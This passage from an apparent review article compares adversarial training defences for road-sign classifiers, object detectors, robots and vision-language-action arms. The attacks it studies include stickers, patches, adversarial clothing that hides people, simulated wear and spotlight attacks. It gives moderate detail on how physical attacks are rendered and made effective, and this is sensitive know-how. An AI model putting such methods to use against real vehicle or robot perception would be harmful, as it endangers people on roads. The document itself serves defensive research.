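| Study | What the model trained on | Attack | Camera | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Faint noise (L∞) | Stickers on stop signs | No | Accuracy under 50% |
| Wu and colleagues | Faint noise (L∞) | Eyeglass frames | No | Accuracy under 40% |
| Wu and colleagues | Rectangles | Stickers on stop signs | No | Accuracy over 90% |
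| Hingun and colleagues | Patches | Small patch, Faster R-CNN | No | 3.8% of signs missed (15.4%) |
| Hingun and colleagues | Patches | Large patches, YOLOF | No | 57.7% of signs missed (72.8%) |
| Li and colleagues | Faint noise (L∞) | Clothing texture | No | Average precision 30.5% (0.2%) |
| Li and colleagues | Patches and faint noise | Clothing texture | No | Average precision 60.2% (0.2%) |
| Irshad and colleagues | Simulated damage | Simulated damage | No | Accuracy 50.7% (4.6%) |
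| *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* | Attacked pictures | Clothes designed for an undefended detector | Yes | Attack success rate 5.5% |
| *ARMOR* | The study's own method | Patch on a car roof | Yes | Confidence 0.75 (0.01) |

### Faint noise and rectangles

Wu and colleagues added stickers to 40 digital pictures of stop signs, and eyeglass frames to pictures of ten people's faces. They attacked each network with full knowledge of it. Against the stickers, most versions of L∞ training did at best slightly better than ordinary training. The best version, which raised the bound in stages to 16/255, had an accuracy below 50% under the stronger attacks. Against the eyeglass frames, the best version's accuracy stayed under 40%, and it classified fewer than 70% of the unaltered faces correctly.

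Adversarial training did work against the attack it was designed for. A face-recognition network trained in stages on noise of up to 16/255 classified 73.6% of images correctly under noise of up to 8/255, which reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the weak results against physical attacks to the mismatch between those attacks and faint noise, rather than to networks being unable to learn from the noise.

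Arithmetic on a linear classifier suggests that training against noise could even make stickers more effective. If a sticker can change each input it covers by c, it can lower the score by at most

c × (the sum of |wᵢ| over the inputs it covers)

Noise can affect every input, so training against it favours a small total weight, even if a few inputs carry most of it. In the earlier stop sign example, the first classifier had 3,072 weights of size 0.03. The second had 100 weights of size 0.1 and resisted noise much better. Suppose a sticker covers 25 of the inputs each classifier uses and changes them all by 0.63 in the harmful direction. It lowers the first classifier's score by 0.47, from 2 to 1.53, and its confidence from 88% to 82%. It lowers the second's score by 1.58, from 1.5 to −0.08, so its confidence drops from 82% to 48% and its answer is wrong.

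Wu and colleagues replaced the noise with rectangles. For each training picture, they moved a plain grey rectangle around to find where it raised the loss most, then ran PGD on the pixels inside it. The search is slow because a 7-by-7-pixel square has 676 possible positions in a 32-by-32-pixel picture. A faster version used the gradient to pick ten promising positions and tried only those.

Training on the squares raised accuracy against the stickers to over 90% with the full search and about 85% with the faster one. The network still recognized every clean stop sign, but its accuracy across all types of sign was about 95%, compared with 98.7% after ordinary training. The test had only 40 stop signs, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, but the improvement over L∞ training is far larger than that.

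Training on rectangles also helped against attacks of other shapes. The network trained this way resisted adversarial eyeglass frames much better than any network trained on noise, and it remained highly robust to patches that covered a fifth of a face picture. These results are better evidence than a test that repeats the training attack, although all of these attacks make strong changes to a limited area. For signs, training on squares worked significantly better than training on longer rectangles of almost the same area, but for faces the shape made little difference.

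### Patches on real street scenes

Hingun and colleagues wanted a test more realistic than adding stickers to close-cropped images of signs, and much larger than would be practical with real prints. They collected 14,651 signs from 8,433 street photographs from around the world. For each sign, they worked out how a patch stuck to it would have looked in that photograph.

They first used each sign's outline to find reference points, such as its corners. These determine how to stretch and tilt the patch so that it appears to lie flat on the sign. They then adjusted the patch for the light. If P is a pixel value in the digital patch, its value in the photograph is

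αP + β

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. Both come from the sign's own pixels. β is the value that a fifth of them fall below, and α is the difference between β and the value that a fifth of them exceed. If these two values are 0.1 and 0.5 for a sign in the shade, then β is 0.1 and α is 0.4. Black in the patch becomes 0.1 and white becomes 0.5, so only 40% of the contrast remains.

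Without this adjustment, a patch keeps its full contrast even on a sign in deep shade. When Hingun and colleagues left the adjustment out, the attack success rate rose by 23 percentage points on the detector YOLOF and by 14 on Faster R-CNN. A simpler method of positioning and tilting the patch had less effect.

They checked their method by photographing 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a printed patch, and comparing the printed patches with rendered ones. The typical error in the pixel values was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is acceptable for a patch with strong contrasts, but it is more than three times the usual bound of 8/255 on faint perturbations, so the method would be a poor way to test them.

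#### What the training achieved

The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the detector and used five photographs to compute one patch for each type of sign. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the sign or gave it the wrong label. The small patch was 10 inches square, about 9% of the area of a 36-inch stop sign. The large attack used two 10-by-20-inch patches, which together would cover about 37% of the same sign.

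Hingun and colleagues trained detectors adversarially by computing a new patch for each training example and putting it in a random position. The small patch raised Faster R-CNN's miss rate from 4.3% to 15.4% with ordinary training, but only from 3.1% to 3.8% with adversarial training. YOLOF's miss rate rose from 18.5% to 33.7% with ordinary training and from 21.0% to 22.5% with adversarial training. Hingun and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may be enough to protect against patch attacks in the real world.

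That is too optimistic for large patches. The adversarially trained YOLOF still missed 57.7% of signs with them. Hingun and colleagues argue that patches of this size are likely to draw attention. But they point out that earlier attacks on stop signs used patches about as large, and most people would take stickers on a sign for vandalism.

The low miss rates may also depend on how many photographs the attacker had. A second version of the benchmark sorts the signs into 11 groups by shape and size, and gives the attacker 50 photographs per group instead of five. In this version, large patches succeeded against an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN 53.6% of the time, while in the main version the adversarially trained model missed only 13.9% of signs with large patches. The two versions differ in other ways too, so the number of photographs may not explain the whole gap.

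Hingun and colleagues also computed a separate patch for each photograph in the second version, which raised the small patch's success rate against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%. A real sticker can't change from one frame to the next, so 16.0% probably overstates how often one would succeed.

#### A detector that did better under attack

After adversarial training, the third detector, DINO, missed more signs without patches (9.4%) than with small patches (1.8%) or large ones (3.6%). Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to some of the patches. They also tried small patches computed for individual photographs and others transferred from different detectors, but none succeeded more than 3% of the time. They tentatively conclude that the detector really is robust, but call for more research because the result is surprising.

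A detector could get this result by learning that a patch usually means a sign, since the test patches were always on signs. The phishing filters that did better on scrambled emails may have learned a similar shortcut. A detector that relied on this shortcut would be hard to fool with patches on signs, but it might report signs wherever it found a patch. Testing it with patches on walls and parked vans would show whether this happens.

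It is also unclear whether adversarial training makes detectors worse on clean images. Hingun and colleagues state in their conclusion that it lowered average precision on these images by about 5 percentage points. But in their main results, average precision without patches rose from 72.9% to 73.3% for Faster R-CNN, from 54.8% to 55.0% for YOLOF and from 68.2% to 74.2% for DINO. An earlier version of the paper covered only the benchmark with 11 groups, so the 5-point figure may come from that version.

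### Clothes that hide a person

A pattern printed on clothes can cover much more of its target than a sticker on a sign. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), Li and colleagues point out that a range of earlier defences had been tested only against patches. They tested their own defence against a patch and two kinds of clothing, one with a repeating texture and one with a camouflage pattern. They added the patch to photographs of people, and put the clothing on a computer-generated person placed in photographs of real scenes. They designed each attack with full knowledge of the defended detector.

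PBCAT combines strong changes to small areas with faint changes across the whole picture. During training, each object in a picture has a 50% chance of getting a square patch at a random place. The method divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes are likely to harm the detector most. It also adds noise of up to 4/255 to the whole picture.

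When Li and colleagues doubled the width of the training patches, the detector's average precision against the repeating texture fell from 50.8% to 24.6%, even though larger patches seem the obvious way to prepare a detector for patterned clothes. They suspect that large patches destroy too much information about the object. Faint noise, by contrast, can cover the whole object and still leave it recognizable.

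Adversarial training greatly improved Faster R-CNN's precision under attack. Against the repeating texture, average precision was 0.2% with ordinary training, 30.5% with L∞ training and 60.2% with PBCAT. The texture still reduced the PBCAT-trained detector's precision by about a third, from 92.5% on the same kind of scene without an attack. Against the camouflage pattern, average precision was 0.3% with ordinary training, 39.6% with L∞ training and 56.4% with PBCAT. On ordinary, unattacked photographs of people, PBCAT scored slightly lower than ordinary training, at 95.4% compared with 96.2%.

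Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against clothes. Average precision was 1.6% under the repeating texture and 0.8% under the camouflage. It didn't help against patches either, where average precision was 35.4%, slightly below the ordinary detector's 37.3%. That rose to 72.8% when Li and colleagues added the faint noise to the training. Hingun and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on patches alone helped their Faster R-CNN a lot. The two studies used different objects, patches and training procedures, and neither tested which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

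Small gaps in these results mean little. The full PBCAT method scores 63.3% against the repeating texture in the comparison of its components but 60.2% in the main results, although both figures should be for the same detector.

#### Other detectors and defences

L∞ training was much less reliable on other detectors. These are the figures for average precision under attack:

| Detector | Attack | Ordinary training | L∞ training | PBCAT |
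|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Patch | 53.9% | 29.9% | 58.0% |
| FCOS | Repeating texture | 0.0% | 30.1% | 55.1% |
| FCOS | Camouflage | 0.1% | 17.7% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR | Patch | 2.4% | 23.5% | 56.3% |
| DN-DETR | Repeating texture | 0.3% | 0.0% | 16.8% |
| DN-DETR | Camouflage | 2.8% | 0.1% | 56.8% |

On FCOS, L∞ training nearly halved precision against patches. The linear example shows one way this could happen, though the cause in a real detector may differ. On DN-DETR, L∞ training helped against patches but failed against both kinds of clothing. PBCAT did better than ordinary training in all six tests, but its score against the repeating texture ranged from 16.8% on DN-DETR to 60.2% on Faster R-CNN. A good result on one detector therefore doesn't reliably predict how well the method will work on another.

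Li and colleagues also tested ten defences of other kinds, most of which try to find patches or suppress their effects. None scored above 6.0% against either kind of clothing. Against patches, one of the ten, Jedi, scored 64.4%, while the two L∞ methods they tested scored 56.1% and 54.6%. This contradicts their claim that L∞ training outperformed all of these defences. One of the L∞ methods also scored only 1.4% against the repeating texture.

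### Simulated and real damage

Road signs naturally fade, rust and crack. Irshad and colleagues trained an image generator to add realistic wear to clean signs, using pictures of damaged and undamaged ones. Their attack searches for wear that makes a classifier mislabel the sign. In a survey of 32 people, the altered images scored 3.66 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.17 for real signs.

For adversarial training, they altered half of the training pictures in this way. This raised accuracy under attack from 4.6% to 50.7% on one set of signs and from 1.3% to 36.4% on the other. Accuracy on clean signs rose from 96.5% to 98.0% on the first set and stayed at 99.6% on the second.

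The attack therefore still caused errors on about half of the signs in one set and almost two thirds in the other, even though the networks had trained on the same kind of damage. A defence that uses an image generator to clean up each picture before classification did better, with 52.5% and 48.5%. But it lowered accuracy on clean signs by more than 4 points on the first set and 13 on the second.

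The most useful result may be for signs that nobody has attacked. On pictures of signs with real damage, accuracy was 90.1% after ordinary training, 93.4% after training on common image faults, and 95.4% after training on the simulated damage. The last figure means less than half the error rate of ordinary training. Training on the simulated damage therefore seems to have improved how the network handles worn signs in particular, not just bad pictures in general.

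Irshad and colleagues also printed attacked speed limit signs and photographed them with a phone, indoors and outdoors. The printed signs fooled a classifier in the examples they show. They don't report testing an adversarially trained classifier this way.

### Tests with printed attacks

There is much less evidence from cameras than from digital images. Li and colleagues tested PBCAT on four videos of people in adversarial clothes, filmed indoors and outdoors. An ordinary Faster R-CNN often missed the people, while one trained with PBCAT detected them "in most frames", but they give no detection rates. The videos came from the researchers who designed the clothes and published that work two and three years before PBCAT. The clothes were therefore not designed to defeat PBCAT, which made this test much easier than the digital ones, where the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

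*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* reports success rates for physical attacks on an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. The researchers filmed a person turning in circles and ran the detector on the video. Clothes designed to fool an undefended detector succeeded 5.47% of the time, and those designed to fool a detector with a different defence succeeded 7.81% of the time.

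These low rates apply to an attacker who hasn't prepared for adversarial training. The researchers also designed clothes against three detectors at once, including the adversarially trained one, and found that one set could break multiple defences in the physical world. So a camera test that uses only attacks designed for other models can make a defence look safer than it is.

The same caution applies to *ARMOR*, from August 2026, which describes a way of training aerial detectors to rely on features of the object itself. In its physical test, the attacker computed a patch using the original detector, printed it and stuck it on the roof of a car. The original detector's confidence was 0.01, compared with 0.38 for a version fine-tuned without ARMOR and 0.75 for one trained with it. Half of the improvement came with ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because it changed the detector enough that the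 patch no longer matched it well. An attacker who computed a new patch for the ARMOR detector might lower its confidence further. The ARMOR detector also did worse than the alternatives on unattacked pictures with motion blur.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, August 2026), another study, left out adversarial training. It compared ten defences for sign classifiers against stickers, shadows and light, and allowed training only on clean pictures. The study's own method, which guides training with written descriptions of each sign, was the only one that improved robustness in every test. Some gains were small. Against stickers computed on a different model, for example, it raised one network's accuracy from 50.4% to 54.8%.

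#### A benchmark for patch defences

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger camera test, but mainly of defences that work alongside a detector to find and remove patches. In digital pictures, the researchers compared 11 defences against 13 attacks that hide people or create false detections. Averaged over 11 detectors, precision under the hiding attacks was 30.7% without a defence and about 76% with each of the three best defences.

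They then photographed 30 printed patches at three distances, in five levels of light and from a wide range of angles. Defences that had done well digitally generally did well here too, except PAD, which had been one of the three best on digital pictures but fell behind many of the others. It found the patches but often mistook people for patches as well, which caused the detector to make errors. The test used 540 frames, or 18 per patch, too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle for each one.

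Zheng and colleagues also retrained three defences on a large collection of patches and tested them on two types of patch that weren't in its training set. Precision against one type rose from 4.2% to 71.3% with SAC, but only from 18.3% to 22.4% with Ad-YOLO. Training on more varied patches can therefore help a great deal against new attacks, but how much depends on the defence.

Even a good set of photographs covers only some of the views a camera might have of a patch. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that the effect of a fixed patch changes with the camera's path and distance and the target's position. It proposes testing the same patch across many controlled views in a digital reconstruction of a real scene. This allows far more views than photography, but the results depend on the reconstruction's accuracy.

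### When a digital result bounds a physical one

Researchers who test only on digital images often argue that digital attacks are harder to withstand than physical ones. Printing, distance and lighting tend to weaken an attack, so a model that withstands the digital version should also withstand the printed one. Wu and colleagues call their results a lower bound on robustness to actual physical attacks. Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that digital tests are sufficient.

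The argument is valid if the digital attacker could produce every picture that a camera might take of the altered object. In that case,

lowest confidence over all digital pictures ≤ lowest confidence over all camera pictures

where confidence means confidence in the right class. The digital pictures include all the camera pictures, so their minimum can't be higher.

Measurements often support this. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, while printed versions lowered it only to 0.90. Printing had changed the colour of more than 99% of the pixels. But in the test of *ARMOR*, the printed roof patch was nearly as effective as the digital one.

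The bound can fail because a digital attack finds a harmful picture but not necessarily the worst one. An attacker who adjusts a pattern using real photographs may find one that the digital search missed, such as the almost invisible perturbations that worked on photographs but poorly on the digital files. Tests using only digital attacks would not have included those perturbations.

It can also fail because the camera changes the whole picture rather than only the attacked part. Suppose an adversarially trained classifier gets 95% of clean digital pictures right and 90% of attacked ones. Through a car's camera at dusk, it gets only 80% right without any attack. Printing weakens the attack, which now lowers accuracy by 2 points instead of 5, to 78%. If the attack only turns right answers into wrong ones, its success rate has fallen from 5.3% to 2.5%, as the argument predicts. But robust accuracy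 is well below the supposed minimum of 90%, because the digital test bounded only the damage done by the attack, and the classifier's total errors also include those caused by the camera.

A defence can have the same problem. PAD's mistakes about people on camera had little to do with the strength of the printed patches, and a stronger digital attack wouldn't necessarily have revealed them.

The bound also does not preserve the ranking of attacks by harm. In Woo and Lee's aerial results, the strips around a car did more harm than the roof patch in digital images but less in physical tests. A developer who trained a detector only against the attack that did more harm in digital images would have left out the one that did more harm in physical tests.

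Where the bound does hold, a model that resists a digital attack should also resist the printed version, but a model that fails digitally may still cope with a real sticker. Hingun and colleagues found a similar gap between two digital tests of an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. Small patches succeeded 43.9% of the time on artificial signs without realistic lighting, but only 5.1% of the time on real signs with rendered patches. Wu and colleagues' result for training on rectangles is therefore more likely to carry over to real stickers than their result for training on L∞ noise, because the noise-trained network might do better than 50% once printing and distance have weakened the stickers. Predicting either network's accuracy on the road would also require knowing how well it reads unaltered signs through the car's camera.

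## Adversarially trained models on ordinary scenes in robots and vehicles

Most road signs have not been tampered with, and most robots work where nobody is trying to fool them. Adversarial training helps only during an attack, but if it makes a machine slightly worse in ordinary conditions, that loss affects every trip.

### Why small losses grow in a control loop

A robot or self-driving car works in a control loop, where each action changes what the camera captures next. An error on one picture can therefore affect the next, which doesn't happen in an image benchmark. If a steering network turns the car too far, the next picture shows the road from an unusual angle. The training data may contain few such pictures, so another error becomes more likely.

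*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that the errors of a controller trained only on recorded demonstrations can grow with the square of the task's length, whereas those of a controller that can practise and correct itself grow only in proportion to the length.

Suppose a controller makes 100 decisions per run, with a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each. If it recovers immediately after an error, it makes 0.1 wrong decisions per run on average. If one error puts it off course and makes every later decision wrong, the average is about 4.9. Doubling the run to 200 decisions doubles the first average to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the second, to 18.8.

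Whether errors cluster also matters. A sign classifier that is right 95% of the time but makes all its errors in low sun may misread a sign the whole time a vehicle is approaching it.

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives two reasons why driving models that do well on recorded data do worse when they control the car. The models' actions produce views unlike those in the recordings, and learning to copy a driver gives them no feedback on the long-term results of their decisions. Accuracy on recorded images therefore doesn't fully measure how adversarial training affects a robot or vehicle.

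### A robot that follows its operator

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested the effect on a real four-wheeled robot. A person switches the robot on and off with gestures. When on, it follows that person from about a metre away. One network classifies camera pictures as "enable", "disable" or "idle". Another turns 541 laser distance measurements into one of seven movement commands.

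The researchers trained the gesture network on adversarially perturbed images, with bounds of 1 and 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. For the network that controls following, they used a more general method called safety-domain training, which covers a whole class of situations instead of small perturbations. Here, the class is every laser scan with an object less than 20 centimetres ahead, and the network is trained not to drive forward in any of them. Higher safety levels cover more scans. The method calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the trained network's loss over all these scans.

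They then ran each network through seven scenarios:

| Network | Training | Accuracy on unattacked validation data | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | Bound of 1 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | Bound of 2 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Following | Ordinary | 84.7% | Completed 7 of 7 scenarios |
| Following | Safety level 1 | 76.8% | Completed 5 of 7 |
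| Following | Safety level 2 | 73.4% | Completed 4 of 7 |
| Following | Safety level 3 | 53.2% | Completed 0 of 7 |

Only the ordinary following network completed every scenario, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres away. The networks with a safety guarantee were immune to this. At level 1, the robot failed to get around some boxes and through a narrow hallway.

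Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. A transient error is a wrong answer to one input when the network handles all similar inputs well. A systematic error affects every input. With a conditional error, the average loss is high in one kind of situation and low elsewhere.

They classify the gesture errors as transient because they were spread over all seven scenarios. The following network's errors were conditional in that, at levels 1 and 2, they happened only while the robot was driving forward, close to the situations that the safety rule covers. If the network failed a scenario at one level, it also failed that scenario at the stricter levels. This makes sense because a network that must never drive towards a nearby object may also fail to drive forward when there is just enough room.

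Under certain assumptions, safety-domain training provably leaves the average loss at least as high outside the protected situations as inside them. The proof compares situations for a single network, so it doesn't show by itself that ordinary training would have done better; the evidence for that comes from the robot tests.

The 18 misread gestures show the harm from adversarial training that failed, so they do not show how much accuracy a robust network would lose. With a bound of 2, the network classified only 32.5% of the attacked training pictures correctly, about what guessing among three gestures would give. The researchers had only 1,825 training pictures and adjusted only the last few layers of an existing network.

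### What better methods changed

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, repeated the comparison with newer methods and 456 models. They tried larger networks, vision transformers, smoother components, stronger weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which makes harmful changes to the network's weights as well as to the pictures during training. This time they used recorded data and a driving simulator, and ran no new tests on the physical robot.

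In the driving task, each network estimated the curve of the road from camera images and controlled a car in a simulator built from real driving data. Each network drove 100 times in each of four conditions, and a run counted as a crash if the car left the road. The training data came from two of these conditions, summer and winter, and most networks trained without perturbations completed all 200 runs in them without a crash. No network trained with large perturbation bounds drove safely, although the larger network and the vision transformer did best.

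The autumn and night runs tested conditions absent from the training data. Adversarial training made every type of network perform significantly worse in these runs, especially in autumn. Smoother components, which had improved robustness on image benchmarks, led to more crashes.

The gesture task gave a much better result. The researchers now trained all the layers and collected 459 new pictures to estimate accuracy in actual use. The table shows some of the results, with attacks of up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale:

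| Network | Training | Accuracy on new pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Bound of 8 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| ViT-Small | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Bound of 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large | Bound of 8, with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

(Accuracy under attack can be higher than accuracy on new pictures because the researchers attacked pictures from the original, easier collection.)

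Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude, which fits the driving results but not these. Compared with the best ordinary network, the large transformer with AWP was 5.2 points less accurate on new pictures and 88.9 points more accurate under attack. It was also slightly more accurate on new pictures than the same transformer with ordinary training, though chance could explain the difference. The team's earlier robot tests suggested that gesture control needs over 90% accuracy, and 88.9% falls just short.

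Using a larger network did not solve the problem by itself. With a bound of 4, ResNet101 got 41.5% of the new pictures right, almost the same as if it had called every picture "idle", while the smaller ResNet50 got 68.6%. On the laser task, larger networks improved accuracy under the safety rules by only a few points, and none reached the 80% the robot needed.

### Fog, blur and rain

The autumn and night crashes raise the question of how adversarial training affects pictures that nobody has attacked but that differ from the training data. The answer depends on the kind of difference. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compares an ordinary network with networks trained on perturbations of different sizes. These are the percentages of altered pictures that they classified correctly:

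| Change to the picture | Ordinary training | Perturbation size 2 | Perturbation size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 28.4 | 85.4 | 80.6 |
| Motion blur | 59.1 | 81.8 | 75.9 |
| Snow | 62.4 | 87.5 | 80.0 |
| Brightness | 83.1 | 91.8 | 82.1 |
| Fog | 72.4 | 74.4 | 59.1 |
| Contrast | 55.3 | 58.6 | 42.0 |

Training on small perturbations helped with all six changes. Training on larger ones still helped with noise, blur and snow, but lowered performance by over 13 points on fog and contrast.

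A plausible reason is that fog shrinks the differences in brightness between pixels. If the letters on a sign normally differ from the background by 60 steps of brightness, thick fog might reduce this to 6. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps per pixel has learned to ignore differences that small, including those that form the letters.

Older studies found the same weakness. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that adversarial training significantly lowered accuracy in severe fog and low contrast, but worked better than training on random noise for every kind of blur. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that L∞ training could strongly reduce robustness to common image corruptions on ImageNet, especially fog and contrast.

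*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) is more favourable to adversarial training. On the small images of CIFAR-10, training that limited the total size of the perturbation helped with every type of corruption. But the paper also reports that all the methods it compared did worse on fog and contrast. The large gains on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger images, since Hesse and colleagues found no clear benefit against common corruptions in their pairs of ImageNet networks.

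*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested a small road-sign classifier on pictures with five levels of snow and rain. In the heaviest rain, it was 57.9% accurate with ordinary training and 54.0% accurate with adversarial training on perturbations bounded at 8/255. Neither kind of training kept accuracy above 70% in the heaviest snow, and calibration error exceeded 30% with both.

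The researchers also kept the same training objective but replaced pixel noise with weather. They used an image generator trained to add snow or rain to a clean picture, and searched its settings for the weather that raised the classifier's loss most. Training with moderate rain raised accuracy in the heaviest rain to 70.2%, but training with the heaviest rain raised it only to 62.8%. In the heaviest snow, accuracy was about 76% and the calibration error was about 20%.

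Adding weather with random settings gave most of this benefit without an attacker and took much less computation. Its best results were significantly worse in only one of four comparisons, accuracy in heavy rain. Irshad and colleagues' training on simulated wear similarly helped with real damage. Both methods changed the training images in ways that resemble what the camera would actually record.

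*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that adversarial training reduced a complete driving model's average error in planned paths by 0.15 under six natural faults, including frost, snow and altered contrast. This measure compares the model's plans with reference paths, so it doesn't show whether the car would have stayed on the road.

### Robot arms that follow written instructions

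Vision-language-action models take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bread on the plate", and output a robot's movements. Researchers have recently trained them to resist several kinds of disturbance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, trained the visual part of three models on adversarial patches. Guo and colleagues trained models on worst-case noise in the images and movements, combined with changes such as blur and reworded instructions. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained models on random changes in colour and lighting to prepare them for a spotlight attack.

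The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks when nobody disturbed them.

| Study | Setting | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulation, average of six tests | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Simulation | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | Real arm | 100% | 100% |
| Watanabe and colleagues, all colours varied | Real arm, task that depends on colour | 78.8% | 48.8% |
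| Watanabe and colleagues, hue kept fixed | Real arm, task that depends on colour | 78.8% | 95.0% |

In simulation, the losses on ordinary scenes are small. Zhang and colleagues found that success fell in all six tests. Each fall could be due to chance, but the consistent pattern means that adversarial training probably lowered success by a point or two. With patches on both cameras, training raised success from 22.2% to 96.2% on one set of tasks. When the researchers computed new patches for the trained model, success was still 85.4%. On a set of longer tasks, it was only 43.8% with new patches, up from 10.0%.

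Guo and colleagues also found gains without an attacker. In simulation, their method raised the success rate from 51.4% to 93.8% when the pictures contained random noise, and raised it slightly under motion blur and changed lighting. On the real arm, it succeeded much more often than ordinary training under disturbances, even with 100 demonstrations of a task (95% compared with 65%). The 100% scores on the undisturbed arm are less informative, because tasks that every method can complete may be too easy to reveal a small loss.

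Watanabe and colleagues show that simulations can miss a large loss of performance on ordinary scenes. Training with all colours varied barely changed success in two of three simulated sets of tasks. But the trained model did equally well on greyscale pictures, which means it had stopped using colour. When they asked a real arm to pick up either a red or a blue ball, 90% of its failures involved the wrong colour. Keeping hue fixed during training solved this problem for one model and raised its success under a spotlight from 21.3% to 88.8%. A second model improved only from 47.5% to 51.3% without the spotlight, which could be chance. The researchers call their method adversarial training, but it samples lighting changes at random instead of searching for the worst one.

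In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, printed patches cut the original models' average success rate from 68.0% to 20.3%, and adversarial training raised the rate with patches to 48.5%. The researchers report success without patches only for the original models, so it is unknown whether, or by how much, adversarial training lowers the arm's success on ordinary scenes.

### Whether the protection is worth the cost

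One view is that attacks are so rare that even a small loss in ordinary use is too much. This is easy to work out if all failures are equally harmful. If p is the share of runs with an attack, the training reduces the total number of failures only if

p × (failures prevented per attacked run) > (1 − p) × (failures added per ordinary run)

In Zhang and colleagues' most favourable simulated case with new patches, training prevented 63.2 failures per 100 attacked runs and added 0.8 per 100 ordinary runs. It is therefore a net benefit only if more than one run in 80 is under attack. No evidence suggests real robots or cars face attacks that often. The threshold falls to about one in 7,900 if a failure under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, which is conceivable when an attacker can choose where a car fails. These thresholds are rough because the 0.8 could be due to chance.

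The other view is that better training can remove the added failures in ordinary use. If a trained model fails less often in ordinary use, the right side of the formula becomes negative and the training is worthwhile even without attacks. The results for weather on road signs and for lighting on a real robot arm support this view, but they come from training on realistic changes, often chosen at random. *Crazyflow* (2026) similarly describes training a camera-guided drone with random changes in brightness, contrast, camera position and sensor noise.

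Two studies of driving policies also report better ordinary performance, but they use "adversarial" to mean dangerous traffic rather than altered images, so they don't show that training on perturbed pixels improves driving. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), cars trained in simulation against dangerous traffic completed 77% of their routes in normal traffic, compared with 67% for an earlier adversarial method. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports a 26% lower crash rate than its adversarial baseline after choosing difficult but solvable scenarios.

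Another option is to activate a defence only during an attack. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) suppresses an attack-related feature inside the model when a detector finds signs of a patch. In simulation, this harmed unattacked runs less than suppressing the feature all the time, but one of the two models still performed worse on those runs than it did without the defence.

The case against using pixel-level adversarial training in vehicles is still stronger than the case for it, because the simulated cars crashed more often in ordinary conditions and the weather results offer a better alternative. For robot arms, the performance loss in simulation is now small enough that whether to use adversarial training depends on how likely an attack is.
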